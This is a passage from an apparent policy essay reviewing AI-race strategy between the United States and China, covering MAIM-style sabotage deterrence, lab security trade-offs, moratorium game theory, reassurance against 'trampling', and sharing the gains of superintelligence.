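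Delaney argues that red lines can deter even when they are unclear. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but the uncertainty makes them more careful. China could also begin with small cyberattacks and increase the damage step by step, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate. But the United States might respond by moving its AI underground or spreading training over many sites. It might also misread the first attacks as the start of a larger war.

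Supporters and opponents of MAIM would want opposite preparations. According to Delaney, a supporter should avoid the strongest cybersecurity, so that China can see what American laboratories are doing and sabotage them without bombs. A government that wants to win the race should protect its data centres and promise severe retaliation. The advice to supporters conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, keeping terrorists from stealing dangerous AI models. A laboratory might be able to keep terrorists out while remaining open to Chinese spies, but it would be odd to design security that way.

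China might also try small, deniable attacks simply to keep up, since a six-month delay would remove most or all of the current American lead. It could do this even if it never expected the United States to disarm or dominate it, which is the fear behind MAIM. The United States might find such attacks hard to distinguish from the beginning of MAIM.

### Restraint

A state can show restraint by agreeing with its rival to stop developing superintelligence, or by limiting what it does with its own lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's self-interest. The result depends partly on how large the winner's advantage is and how uncertain states are. The paper finds limited room for a moratorium at present, but also signs that this is beginning to change.

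A very large prize makes an agreement on restraint more valuable, because each side avoids the risk of losing everything, but it also makes cheating more rewarding. Aschenbrenner expects the incentive to cheat to prevail, since a state that secretly restarted its programme could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary moratorium, because nobody could verify it and militaries want the capabilities it would prohibit. If the prize is only a temporary advantage in conventional war, cheating is less dangerous, but governments also have less reason to accept a halt to all advanced AI. If the danger is a disarming strike, narrower limits would be more suitable, such as limits on drones that track missile submarines.

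The leader could also try to convince its rivals that it will not destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the word "trampling" for the fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Governments that fear this might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Reassurance is therefore most useful when rivals believe a disarming strike or permanent dominance is possible, but that is also when they have most reason to doubt any promise.

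Tan suggests sharing the gains so that losing the race is less terrible. In the example above, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, the loser would need to receive about 49.5% of the value for the suicide region to disappear. Few governments would believe a rival's promise to hand over nearly half of what superintelligence produced. China would depend less on such a promise if its submarines were still safe.
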